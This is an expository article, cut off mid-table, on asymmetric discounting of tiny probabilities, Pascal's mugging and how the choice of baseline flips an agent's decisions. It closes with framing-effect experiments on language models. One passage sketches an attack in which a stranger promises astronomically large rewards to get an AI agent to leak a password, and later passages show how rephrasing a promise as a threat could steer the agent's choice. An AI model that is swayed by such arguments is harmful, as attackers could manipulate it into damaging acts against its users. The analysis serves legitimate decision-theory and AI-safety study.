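# Gains, losses and the choice of baseline when an AI agent discounts small probabilities unequally

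## Tiny probabilities, huge stakes and asymmetric discounting

Asymmetric discounting is a rule for choosing under uncertainty in which an agent ignores very small chances of great gains but gives very small chances of great losses their full weight. The rule modifies expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of how to choose rationally given one's aims. Philosophers have looked for modifications because expected utility theory implies strange choices when the stakes are enormous and the probabilities tiny. An AI agent that applied the theory literally would make those choices.

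### Expected utility

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. To find the expected utility of a prospect X, multiply the utility u(o) of each outcome o by its probability p(o) and add up the results:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

The agent should then choose the prospect with the highest total. Suppose a farmer can sell a crop today, for a utility of 6, or wait a month. Waiting has a utility of 10 if the weather holds (probability 0.7) and 0 if it doesn't. The expected utility of waiting is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the farmer should wait.

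Now a stranger offers to swap the crop for a ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize with a utility of 100 billion. The ticket has an expected utility of 100. On this theory, the farmer should take it, despite almost certainly ending up with nothing. This follows because, if utilities have no upper limit, a large enough prize can make up for any probability above zero.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, calls this consequence Probability Fanaticism and splits it into two claims. Positive fanaticism is the claim that, for any finite good and any probability above zero, there is a larger good such that getting it with that probability, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting the finite good for certain. Negative fanaticism is the corresponding claim about bad outcomes, that any chance of a terrible outcome, however small, is worse than a certain, lesser harm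 if the outcome is terrible enough. The distinction matters because an agent could accept one claim and reject the other. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, also treat bad payoffs separately from good ones.

A case that Kosonen takes from Beckstead and Thomas shows why it is hard for a sensible theory to rule out fanaticism. You have one year to live, and the devil offers you ten happy years instead, with probability 0.999. You accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps making offers that multiply the payoff by ten and reduce its probability by 0.1%. Each trade looks like an improvement. After 50,000 of them, you have about a 1 in 5 billion trillion chance of an unimaginably long life, and you die soon afterwards. Anyone who wants to avoid that ending has to turn down one of the trades or deny that a chain of improvements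 is an improvement.

### Pascal's mugging, as a threat and as a promise

The AI researcher Eziezer Yudkowsky gave the problem its usual name in a blog post, *Pascal’s Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation for very large numbers, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger. You surely think the stranger is lying, but your probability that he is telling the truth is nowhere near as small as 3^^^^3 is large, so the expected loss of life from refusing far outweighs the five dollars.

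Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that assigns probabilities roughly by Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. This method gives a hypothesis a lower probability when the shortest computer program that describes it is longer. A very short program can compute 3^^^^3, so a mugger can raise the number of victims enormously while barely lowering the probability of his story. A person would laugh and walk on, but a machine that simply executes the calculation would not dismiss him that way. Yudkowsky worried that anyone could exploit such a machine, even a philosopher who was joking, and he offered no solution that satisfied him.

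Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the threat into a promise in *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. Pascal's wallet holds ten livres, which are worth one happy day to him, or 1 Util. The mugger says he has magical powers and will use them to reward Pascal tomorrow in exchange for the wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is therefore 100 Utils against a loss of 1, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

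All the quantities in both stories are finite, so Pascal can't dismiss the muggers' arguments by appealing to the paradoxes of infinity, as he could with the original wager about God. An expected utility maximizer pays both the mugger who threatens and the one who promises.

For AI agents, this starts to look like a security problem. Razdan describes the attack in *Bounding the Long Tail*, an undated preprint. An attacker wants the agent to do something with a bad result, of utility U(O), and promises a reward of utility U(R) for doing it. If the agent gives the promise a probability p, the act has an expected utility of p × U(R) + U(O). Suppose leaking a password has a utility of −1,000 and p is one in a trillion. Any promised reward with a utility above 10¹⁵ then makes the expected utility positive, and the attacker can always promise more. Razdan reports no attack on a real system, but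 the formula is enough to support the argument if the agent really does maximize an unbounded utility.

### Ignoring small probabilities

One obvious remedy is to ignore probabilities that are too small to take seriously. The idea is older than expected utility theory. In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed what became the St. Petersburg game. In its modern form, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* shows that each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected winnings (½ × $2, ¼ × $4 and so on), so the total has no limit, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play.

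Bernoulli's explanation, in a 1714 letter translated in Richard Pulskamp's *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), was that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they might pay. In 1728 he applied this to a version of the game that pays 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on. If a player treats every chance of 1/32 or less as zero, only the first four payoffs remain, each contributing half a coin, so the game is worth 2 coins. Bernoulli admitted he could not say exactly where the cut-off should be.

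The modern form of the idea is probability discounting: choose a threshold t, treat every probability below t as if it were zero, and maximize expected utility with what is left. Proposals for t differ wildly. Kosonen lists three:

| Who | Threshold t | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A healthy man of 56 ignores his chance of dying within a day |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The gap between a man's daily risk of death at 37 and at 47, which worries nobody |
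| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Subjective, within reason |

Even Monton's tiny threshold is high enough for Pascal to keep his wallet. Pascal gives the promise a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, which is below the threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, so he ignores the promised days and counts handing over the wallet only as a loss of 1 Util. If he had thought the promise only ten times more likely, its probability would have been above the threshold and he would have handed over the wallet. Kosonen makes the general point that no threshold excludes all the objectionable gambles and only those, since there is always an objectionable gamble with a probability just above it.

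Probability discounting has other problems. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, so an agent that treated each order as a separate outcome would have to ignore all of them. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule leads either to verdicts much like the fanatical ones or to circular preferences.

Some remedies don't use a threshold. One is to cap utility, but then, as Kosonen notes, saving some very large number of lives for certain is better than an almost certain chance of saving any larger number. Another is to keep expected utility as it is and examine the probabilities more closely. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue that Pascal may discount the mugger's reward if he might just as well receive many similar, less noticeable rewards for keeping his wallet. That may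 well be the right view of muggers, but the agent would have to consider many possibilities that nobody has mentioned, and a threshold is much easier to build.

### Why discount only the gains?

Bernoulli was thinking of winnings, while Buffon and Condorcet based their thresholds on the risk of death, which is a loss. Recent versions of the rule cover both gains and losses. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, would discount very small probabilities to zero whatever the utilities attached to them. An agent built this way ignores both the mugger's promise and any sufficiently improbable catastrophe.

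People who run dangerous systems take very small probabilities seriously, and Lewis (2022) collects examples in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and Lewis puts the chance that a failed engine brings down an airliner at no more than one in a million flights. Airlines still fit a second engine, and pilots still rehearse the failure in simulators. Building collapses are about as rare, at perhaps one per million structure-years. Astronomers watch for asteroids, though the chance of one destroying life on Earth is between one in a million and one in 10 million per century. An agent that applied Buffon's threshold would ignore all of these risks.

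An agent using Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion would act on a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, because that chance is far above the threshold. So the case against ignoring disasters depends a good deal on the threshold, t. But a very low t isn't a full answer, for two reasons.

The probabilities an agent faces depend on how its decisions are divided. Lewis estimates that failing to look both ways before crossing a road carries about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury each time, which adds up over a lifetime of crossings. A single inspection or pre-flight briefing changes the chance of a disaster far less than the whole safety programme does. An agent that judges each precaution separately could therefore dismiss them all.

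The other reason is that a low threshold makes the agent vulnerable to more muggers. A stranger with a good enough story can exploit any probability between 1 in 2 quadrillion and one in a million. If a single threshold t applies to both false promises and accidents, raising it to protect against false promises weakens the protection against accidents.

Asymmetric discounting removes that conflict by applying t only to gains. The designer can set t as high as seems prudent, and the agent will still take a one-in-a-billion meltdown seriously. Treating the two kinds of error differently makes intuitive sense, because an agent that wrongly ignores a promise misses a windfall and carries on as before, while one that wrongly ignores a hazard may destroy something irreplaceable. Razdan lets the threshold vary with the agent and the setting, but his agent would still ignore every outcome below it,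 good or bad. He bases the threshold on the probability that the agent's own reasoning breaks down. To the objection that the agent might then ignore a very improbable nuclear meltdown, he replies that most catastrophic risks are far more probable than such a breakdown. For risks that are both severe and very unlikely, he relies on specialized safety analyses that run outside the agent's everyday decisions and can use different thresholds.

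The asymmetry has a drawback when the agent meets both muggers. To compare the two cases, suppose Yudkowsky's mugger uses Bostrom's numbers. He threatens 1,000 quadrillion days of misery at −1 Util each, the agent gives the threat a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, and the wallet is again worth 1 Util. Assume also that paying removes the threat entirely and that t is Monton's 1 in 2 quadrillion.

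| Rule | Bostrom's promise | Yudkowsky's threat |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Paying 99, refusing 0: pays | Paying −1, refusing −100: pays |
| Probability discounting | Paying −1, refusing 0: refuses | Paying −1, refusing 0: refuses |
| Asymmetric discounting | Paying −1, refusing 0: refuses | Paying −1, refusing −100: pays |

With 3^^^^3 deaths at stake, the right-hand column becomes even more lopsided. In Kosonen's terms, asymmetric discounting rejects positive fanaticism and keeps the negative kind. A designer might accept this to get an agent that takes real hazards seriously. The drawback is considerable, though, because a mugger can make a threat as easily as a promise, and can switch to threats if promises fail.

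The mugger may only have to describe his plans differently, not change them. Hiller and Hasan remark in a footnote that Pascal risks losing his wallet if he pays, but that there is also "a huge risk in missing out on quadrillions of days of happiness". Described like that, the promise in Bostrom's story begins to sound like a threat. Kosonen's definition of fanaticism raises the same issue. It involves a small chance of a great payoff "and otherwise nothing", where "nothing" means keeping the status quo or baseline outcome. A baseline is the situation or prospect against which outcomes count as gains or losses. Expected utility theory ranks options the same way whatever the baseline, but an asymmetric agent can't apply its threshold until something has settled which outcomes are gains. Pascal's natural baseline is the evening he was having before the mugger spoke, but why measure from there,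 and so treat the thousand quadrillion happy days as a gain he can ignore rather than a loss he must take seriously?

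## How a forgone gain becomes an averted loss

Kosonen sets out several versions of probability discounting that measure outcomes from a baseline, which she takes to be the prospect of doing nothing. A small change to one of these versions defines asymmetric discounting exactly, which makes it easy to calculate when the agent's choice depends on the baseline.

### The rule in exact form

The simplest version, Baseline State Discounting, works with states of the world, which are the ways things outside the agent's control could turn out. The agent compares an option with the baseline, groups the states in which the two yield the same pair of utilities, and ignores any group with a probability below t.

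Kosonen shows how this goes wrong. A machine draws a number from 1 to 100. One ticket pays $10 on the numbers 1 to 50, $100 on 51 and nothing on the rest. A better ticket is identical except that it pays $100 instead of $10 on 50. If t is 0.03, the agent ignores the $100 prizes on both tickets. The worse ticket then has 50 numbers that pay $10 and the better one has only 49, so the agent picks the worse ticket, even though the better one never pays less.

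Baseline Stochastic Discounting repairs this by dividing gains into layers. For each option, the agent compares the outcome in each state with the baseline and lists the possible gains from the smallest, g₁, to the largest, gₙ. The bottom layer is a gain of g₁, and its probability is the chance of gaining at least g₁. The next layer is the extra amount g₂ − g₁, and its probability is the chance of gaining at least g₂. The agent multiplies each layer by its probability and adds up the results, stopping when the probability falls below t. Both tickets offer a 51% chance of at least $10, so each scores 0.51 × 10 = 5.1. The agent breaks the tie by undiscounted expected utility, which favours the better ticket.

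Kosonen treats losses in the same way and drops their least probable layers too. For asymmetric discounting, change that step and count every loss in full. The score of an option X against a baseline B is then:

V(X | B) = gains − losses

gains = Σ (gₖ − gₖ₋₁) × P(gain ≥ gₖ), over the layers with P(gain ≥ gₖ) ≥ t, where g₀ = 0

losses = Σ p(s) × (shortfall in s), over every state s in which X turns out worse than B

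The baseline scores 0 against itself, and the agent chooses the option with the highest score. In effect, the agent caps the size of improbable gains. If an option offers an even chance of gaining 20 and a one-in-a-million chance of gaining a million, and t is 1/10,000, the agent treats the million as another 20.

One attraction of using a baseline is that it excludes from the comparison any prospects the agent has regardless of its choice. Suppose Pascal thinks he may well go to heaven whatever he does. He then already has a good chance of ending up with something as valuable as a thousand quadrillion happy days, so a rule that discounts only improbable final outcomes wouldn't lead him to ignore the mugger. Kosonen points out that a baseline rule would, because it applies only to what the mugger's offer adds.

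Economists already had a formula of this form. Prospect theory is a psychological account of how people actually choose under risk, and its early versions measured gains and losses from a fixed amount. In *Third-generation prospect theory*, Schmidt, Starmer and Sugden (2008) let the reference point be a gamble. They compare an option with that gamble state by state, and weight the probabilities of gains and losses by separate functions. Their formula becomes the one above if we leave the probabilities of losses unchanged and give a gain's cumulative probability zero weight when it is below t. The result isn't strictly a case of their theory, because they require that a higher probability always gets a higher weight. According to *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026), people tend to give small probabilities too much weight, so the formula doesn't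 describe them either, since it has an asymmetric agent ignore small chances of gain.

### Two baselines and two verdicts

Let t be 1/10,000, Buffon's threshold. A stranger offers the agent a prize with a utility of 1 billion in return for something with a utility of 10. The agent thinks there is one chance in a million that he will deliver. The expected utility of accepting is 1,000 − 10 = 990, and that of refusing is 0.

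| Baseline | Option | If he delivers (1 in 1,000,000) | If he doesn't | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Paying | +999,999,990, ignored | −10 | about −10 |
| Refusing | Refusing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paying | Paying | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paying | Refusing | −999,999,990 | +10 | about −990 |

If the baseline is refusing, the prize is an improbable gain, which the agent ignores. It counts only the cost, so it refuses. If the baseline is paying, going without the prize is an improbable loss, and the agent gives it full weight. That loss outweighs the 10 saved, so the agent pays. The options, outcomes and probabilities are the same in both calculations.

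The reversal happens because one option's gain over the other, in any state, is the other's loss. A little algebra shows how general it is. Since the agent counts everything except the improbable layers of gain,

V(X | B) = EU(X) − EU(B) − (the expected value of the ignored gains)

If refusing is the baseline, paying has an advantage of 990 in expected utility, but the agent ignores gains worth 1,000, which leaves −10, so it refuses. If paying is the baseline, refusing has a disadvantage of 990. The agent then ignores nothing, because the only gain from refusing is the 10 saved, which is almost certain, so it pays. The agent's choice depends on the baseline whenever the long shot has the higher expected utility, but by less than the value of the gains ignored. This is true of every long shot that offers a single improbable prize for a sure price and is worth buying by expected utility, because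 its advantage is the expected value of the prize minus the price.

The equation also shows that discounting can only lower an option's score against the baseline. This favors the baseline, because the agent leaves it only for an option that still scores higher after the discount.

Under expected utility theory, the choice of baseline doesn't affect how an agent ranks its options. An agent that maximizes the expected difference from a baseline B gives each option X the score EU(X) − EU(B), and EU(B) is the same for every option.

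Symmetric discounting gives the same answer from either baseline here too. If the agent ignores improbable losses as well as improbable gains, refusing scores +10 when measured from paying, so the agent still refuses. The reversal in the stranger's offer therefore comes from treating gains and losses differently, and using a baseline isn't enough to cause it.

A baseline can still matter to a symmetric agent when it offers a third point of comparison. Kosonen gives an example in a footnote. Let t be 0.02. A safe bet pays $1 with probability 0.98 and otherwise nothing. A risky bet pays $1 with probability 0.99 and otherwise costs the agent $1 million. If the baseline is having nothing, an agent following her rule ignores the 1% chance of the loss and favours the risky bet. If the agent already holds the risky bet and that is the baseline, switching to the safe bet offers a 1% chance of being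 a million dollars better off and a 1% chance of being a dollar worse off. The agent ignores both, and the tiebreaker favours the safe bet.

The asymmetric agent makes the opposite choices. If its baseline is having nothing, it counts the possible loss in full and prefers the safe bet, as its designer would wish. If its baseline is the risky bet it already holds, escaping the million-dollar loss is a gain with a probability below t, so the agent ignores it. It still counts the 1% chance that switching would leave it a dollar worse off, so it keeps the risky bet, accepting a 1% chance of losing a million dollars to avoid an expected loss of one cent. This is alarming because a rule meant to make the agent careful about disasters leads it to disregard any disaster already included in its baseline.

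Schmidt and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which someone holds ticket 1 in a lottery with 100 tickets and a £100 prize, and can swap it for ticket 2. The swap gives her a 1% chance of being £100 better off and a 1% chance of being £100 worse off. They cite experiments by Bar-Hillel and Neter (1996) in which people were typically unwilling to make such swaps, even when offered a small payment. With a million tickets and a prize with a utility of 1 billion, each ticket has an expected utility of 1,000. If the baseline is keeping its ticket, an asymmetric agent ignores the chance that the new ticket wins but counts the chance that the old one would have won, so it refuses to swap for any bonus below 1,000. If it had started with the other ticket, it would have refused the reverse swap too.

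The swapped ticket plus the bonus is better in a clear sense, since it offers the same chance of the prize as well as the bonus. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) discuss the same defect in the preferences of people who are risk-averse about how much good they themselves do. They argue that such preferences can't be purely benevolent, because they favour the prospect that is worse for the world. Their argument applies equally to an asymmetric agent whose utilities measure how good the world is.

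### Loss aversion and finely divided outcomes

The reversal differs from ordinary loss aversion, which concerns the size of losses. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* defines loss aversion as an asymmetric valuation of losses relative to gains, and treats the weighting of probabilities separately. An agent that counts every loss double but does not reweight probabilities accepts the stranger's offer from either baseline. Measured from refusing, paying scores about 1,000 − 20 = 980, and measured from paying, refusing scores about −2,000 + 10 = −1,990.

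Loss aversion can also cause reversals, but only when the choice is fairly close. If the expected gain were 15 and the cost 10, the same agent would refuse from one baseline, because paying would be worth 15 − 20 = −5, and pay from the other, because refusing would be worth 10 − 30 = −20. Once the expected gain rises above 20, the agent pays from both baselines. With asymmetric discounting, the reversal persists however large the prize is, because from one baseline the agent ignores the prize altogether.

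A separate problem is how finely the agent divides up the possibilities, as with the shuffled pack of cards. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen notes that a pandemic is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, in any particular hour, so an agent that considered each hour separately could ignore the whole risk. Grouping outcomes by utility may not help much, since every second that humanity survives might add a little value and so create a new outcome.

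Layers largely solve this problem for gains. Suppose a 1-in-1,000 chance of gaining about 1,000 consists of a thousand slightly different outcomes, each with a probability of one in a million. An agent that judged each outcome separately would ignore them all. An agent that uses layers still finds a 1-in-1,000 chance of gaining at least the smallest amount, so it counts nearly all of the gain. But the stranger's offer produces a reversal even when the agent uses layers. The offer starts with one improbable state, and dividing that state changes neither score.

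### Four test cases

The stranger's offer is one of four choices useful for comparing baselines. In each, the agent can pay 10, and one state has a probability of one in a million. The table gives the utility in that state, followed by the utility in all other states.

| Case | What the payment buys | Paying | Not paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | A one-in-a-million chance of gaining 1 billion | 999,999,990 / −10 | 0 / 0 |
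| Hazard | Removal of a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1 billion | −10 / −10 | −1,000,000,000 / 0 |
| Long-shot rescue | A one-in-a-million chance of escaping an otherwise certain loss of 1 billion | −10 / −1,000,000,010 | −1,000,000,000 / −1,000,000,000 |
| Revocable ticket | Keeping a free ticket, with a one-in-a-million chance of 1 billion, that is otherwise cancelled | 999,999,990 / −10 | 0 / 0 |

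In all four cases, paying has an expected net value of 990. Its outcome is 999,999,990 better than that of not paying in the improbable state and 10 worse in the others. The agent therefore scores the four cases identically if its baseline is not paying, and refuses to pay in all of them, including the hazard, whereas it pays in all four, including the promise, if its baseline is paying.

A designer who wants the agent to ignore the promise and deal with the hazard therefore needs a baseline other than the agent's two options, such as an uneventful day with a utility of 0 in every state. Measured from that baseline, paying for the promise scores about −10 and refusing scores 0, so the agent refuses. Paying to remove the hazard scores −10 and leaving it scores −1,000, so the agent pays. In the long-shot rescue, every outcome is now a loss, so the agent counts them all in full and pays.

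The revocable ticket shows that even "the situation before the choice" can be ambiguous. The agent has a free ticket now, but the ticket will be cancelled unless the agent pays. If holding the ticket is the baseline, paying scores −10 and losing the ticket scores −1,000, so the agent pays. If the baseline is the situation after the cancellation, the ticket is an improbable gain, so the agent lets it be cancelled.

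In an example from Kosonen that resembles the long-shot rescue, an asteroid is almost certain to hit the Earth. Many crews each operate a defence system that has a tiny chance of stopping it, though enough of the systems together would probably succeed. Each attempt has a small downside. If the baseline is doing nothing, each attempt offers a tiny chance of an enormous gain, so crews who ignore tiny probabilities don't try, and the asteroid hits. Counting small chances of loss in full doesn't change their decision, because saving the Earth is a gain from that baseline.

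The same thing can happen with a catastrophe that is far from certain. Kosonen's imaginary donor, Shivani, could reduce the risk of an AI-driven catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion by giving $10,000 to AI safety work. The catastrophe itself has a probability of about 1 in 1,000, ten times Buffon's threshold. But if the baseline is doing nothing, the relevant probability is the 1-in-10-billion chance that her donation makes the difference, and she ignores it. Greaves and colleagues note in a footnote about a donor who could reduce the risk of human extinction that the tiny probability is that of making a difference, and that extinction itself may be much more likely.

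### Redescription and changed facts

A redescription presents the same options and outcomes against another baseline. A reader can recognize one by listing the outcome of each option in each state without labeling any of them a gain or a loss, as in the table of test cases. "Pay me and you may get a billion" and "refuse and you may miss out on a billion" both match the row for the promise. "Refuse and I may take a billion from you" matches the row for the hazard, because refusing now has a terrible possible outcome that it didn't have before. An agent that changes its choice when a promise becomes a threat is reacting to a change in what could happen, a reason it doesn't have when someone only rephrases the promise.

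The revocable ticket is harder to classify. Its row is identical to the promise's, but the agent already holds the ticket and someone else is about to cancel it. People often think such histories matter. If I take away your lottery ticket, you may have a complaint that you wouldn't have if I had never given you the ticket. We can't tell from the outcomes alone whether an agent should care about this history.

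### The argument that the verdicts are arbitrary

The case against asymmetric discounting can now be put in premises:

1. The agent's choice depends on which outcomes are gains and which are losses.
2. Outcomes are gains or losses only relative to a baseline.
3. For any forgone gain, some baseline makes forgoing it a loss.
4. No baseline has a better claim than the others to be the right one.
5. Therefore, wherever baselines disagree, the agent's choice is arbitrary.

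Denying premise 1 means replacing the rule, perhaps with symmetric discounting or expected utility. Premise 3 is simple arithmetic, since the option that offers the gain can always serve as the baseline. Anyone who wants to keep the rule and reject the conclusion must therefore deny premise 2 or premise 4.

Someone could deny premise 2 by holding that a fixed neutral level of value separates good outcomes from bad ones, whatever the agent's situation. A day of torture would then be bad and a missed day of bliss wouldn't be, whatever the baseline, so the mugger couldn't turn his promise into a threat by rephrasing it.

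Most defenders of a baseline will probably deny premise 4. The present situation, inaction, the agent's expectations and people's entitlements each have some appeal as baselines, but a defender needs to give a reason for choosing one of them. Prospect theory can't provide that reason because it takes the reference point as given. Greaves and colleagues grant "doing nothing" as a baseline for the sake of argument, but add that if the notion is incoherent or morally irrelevant, that counts against every preference that relies on it. The forum post *Better difference-making views* goes further, arguing that anyone who cares only about consequences has no basis for singling out inaction, because labelling an option as inaction doesn't change its consequences.

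An asymmetric agent cannot avoid choosing a baseline by comparing options in pairs, because its ranking of even a single pair can depend on the baseline. If it measures from either paying or refusing, the other option looks worse. A symmetric agent can at least rank each pair consistently, though Greaves and colleagues note that pairwise comparisons lead to cycles for people who are averse to risk in the difference they make.

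*Better difference-making views* suggests using every option as the baseline in turn and adding up the scores. In the stranger's offer, paying gets −10 + 0 = −10 and refusing gets 0 − 990 = −990, so the agent pays. More generally, adding up the scores for two options is equivalent to giving the improbable gains half their normal weight, so the mugger only has to double his promise. The post finds something similar when it compares saving one life for certain with a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million lives, for an agent averse to risk in the difference it makes. The certain option wins slightly when it is the baseline, but the risky option wins by a huge margin when it is the baseline, so the risky option has the higher total.

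The threshold t is also somewhat arbitrary, but an agent has to draw the line somewhere, and a somewhat arbitrary rule can still be useful. Lowering t from 1/10,000 to 1/20,000 affects only gambles with probabilities between those values. Moving the baseline from refusing to paying, however, reverses the agent's decision on every long shot like the stranger's that is worth its price, whatever the size of the prize. If rephrasing an offer is enough to move the baseline, the stranger can determine whether the agent pays.

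## How wording sets the baseline for people and language models

Rephrasing an offer often changes what people choose, and psychologists have studied how and why for more than forty years. Researchers now run similar experiments on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and many software agents. The choices in these experiments are more ordinary than the stranger's offer, with chances like one in three. Most of the experiments change the wording but not the facts.

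### Prospect theory and the disease problem

According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge an outcome as a change from a baseline, which they called a reference point. Someone with £10,000 in the bank is probably pleased if she had £5,000 last week and upset if she had £20,000, although she can buy the same things either way.

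According to *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021), a simple prospect that pays x with probability p has the value w(p) × v(x) in prospect theory. The function w raises low probabilities and lowers moderate and high ones, while v gives the felt value of the gain or loss x. Each further gain or loss has less effect than the one before. The function v is also steeper for losses than for gains, which produces loss aversion.

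In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman used a story about a disease that threatens 600 people to show that wording can set the reference point. Some people chose between two programs described by the lives they would save, and others chose between the same programs described by deaths. Grigaitis (2019) gives the results:

| Wording | Sure program | Gamble | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 saved | 1/3 chance of saving 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | Sure program, 72% |
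| Deaths | 400 die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | Gamble, 78% |

The sure program leaves 200 people alive and 400 dead under both wordings. But "saved" encourages readers to start from all 600 people dying, so that every survivor is a gain, while "die" encourages them to start from nobody dying, so that every death is a loss.

Changing the reference point could reverse the choice. Suppose the felt value of a change of x lives is √x for gains and −√x for losses, and the probabilities are not reweighted. Measured from 600 deaths, the sure program is worth √200 ≈ 14.1 and the gamble is worth ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2, so the sure program has the higher value. Measured from no deaths, the sure program is worth −√400 = −20 and the gamble is worth −⅔ × √600 ≈ −16.3, so the gamble has the higher value.

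Classic decision theory forbids this, because it requires equivalent descriptions to lead to the same choice. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, argues that people's failures to meet this requirement reflect adaptive ways of judging, not just irrationality. That may well be true of people, who can often learn something from a speaker's wording. But an agent that bargains with strangers can't assume they choose their words to inform it.

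### Schelling's tax exemption

Wording can move a baseline even when nothing is uncertain. In *Choice and Consequence* (1984), the economist Thomas Schelling describes asking his students whether the child tax exemption should be larger for rich families than for poor ones. The students thought that would be plainly unfair.

Schelling then pointed out that the tax tables could just as well start from a family with children and add a surcharge for households without any. He asked whether poor childless households should pay as large a surcharge as rich ones, and the students objected to that too. But the exemption and the surcharge are the same sum of money, the difference between what a household pays with children and what it pays without them. If having children reduces every family's tax by $1,000, then every childless household, rich or poor, pays $1,000 more than it would with children.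 Anyone who opposes a larger exemption for the rich must therefore also accept that their surcharge is no larger.

The baseline here is the kind of household that the tax tables treat as normal. The students had strong views about fairness from either baseline, but they can't work out which one to use from the tax each household pays. The example illustrates the premise that no baseline is more justified than the others, though someone could still argue for one of the two on other grounds.

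### Complete and matching descriptions

The two wordings of the disease problem aren't quite equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, so a reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. "400 people will die" could likewise mean that at least 400 will die. Someone who reads the sentences this way has a good reason to like the sure program more under the first wording, because at least 200 people would survive instead of at most 200.

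DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested how much of the effect comes from such gaps. A description can mention only the good side of an option, only the bad side, or both. A sure option and a gamble can therefore be described in nine combinations under each wording, which gives 81 ways to pair a gain version with a loss version. They tested all the combinations on 906 people online and 521 students.

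In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The next table shows how often people took the gamble for four of the 81 pairs.

| Parts of the outcomes mentioned | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
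| Standard version: both sides of the gamble, but only the sure option's good side (gain wording) or bad side (loss wording) | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Both sides of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Gain wording: sure option's good side, gamble's bad side. Loss wording: sure option's bad side, gamble's good side | 11.3% | 82.3% |
| Gain wording: sure option's bad side, gamble's good side. Loss wording: sure option's good side, gamble's bad side | 62.0% | 20.7% |

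Complete descriptions cut the difference from about 24 percentage points to 10. Earlier studies had mostly found that it disappeared, but they were small, and DeKay had 477 people in this comparison alone. The third and fourth rows are more worrying for negotiators, because they show that a speaker who chooses which half of the facts to mention can triple the standard effect or make people gamble more under the gain wording.

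Prospect theory can't easily explain these results, because it doesn't specify how people should treat a phrase like "400 people will not be saved". The account that fits DeKay's data best has no moving reference point. It scores each description by how positive or negative it sounds, and treats "400 people will not be saved" as milder than "no people will be saved". After that adjustment, no significant framing effect is left for wording alone to explain. DeKay had not preregistered this version, but it also did well on the two earlier samples. So the evidence that wording changes people's choices is very strong, but a shift in their baseline is only one of several explanations.

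### Six language models with something to read

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave a version of the disease problem to GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick, and analysed 11,519 choices. The four scenarios involved a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, storm damage to city equipment and a forest fire. In each, a safe option keeps a third of what is at risk, and a risky option keeps everything or nothing. The chance of keeping everything is one in three in two of the scenarios and somewhere between 10% and 50% in the other two.

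The original outbreak and fund scenarios use gain wording, and the storm and fire scenarios use loss wording. With only those four, an apparent effect of wording could come from differences between the scenarios themselves. The researchers therefore wrote a mirrored version of each, with the same facts in the opposite wording. To test whether extra information helps, they also offered the model seven cards on matters such as cost, timing and the worst case, and set a limit of zero, two, three or four that it could open before choosing.

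Their measure is the percentage of safe choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording. The table gives this gap in percentage points, with every topic weighted equally under both wordings.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
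| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

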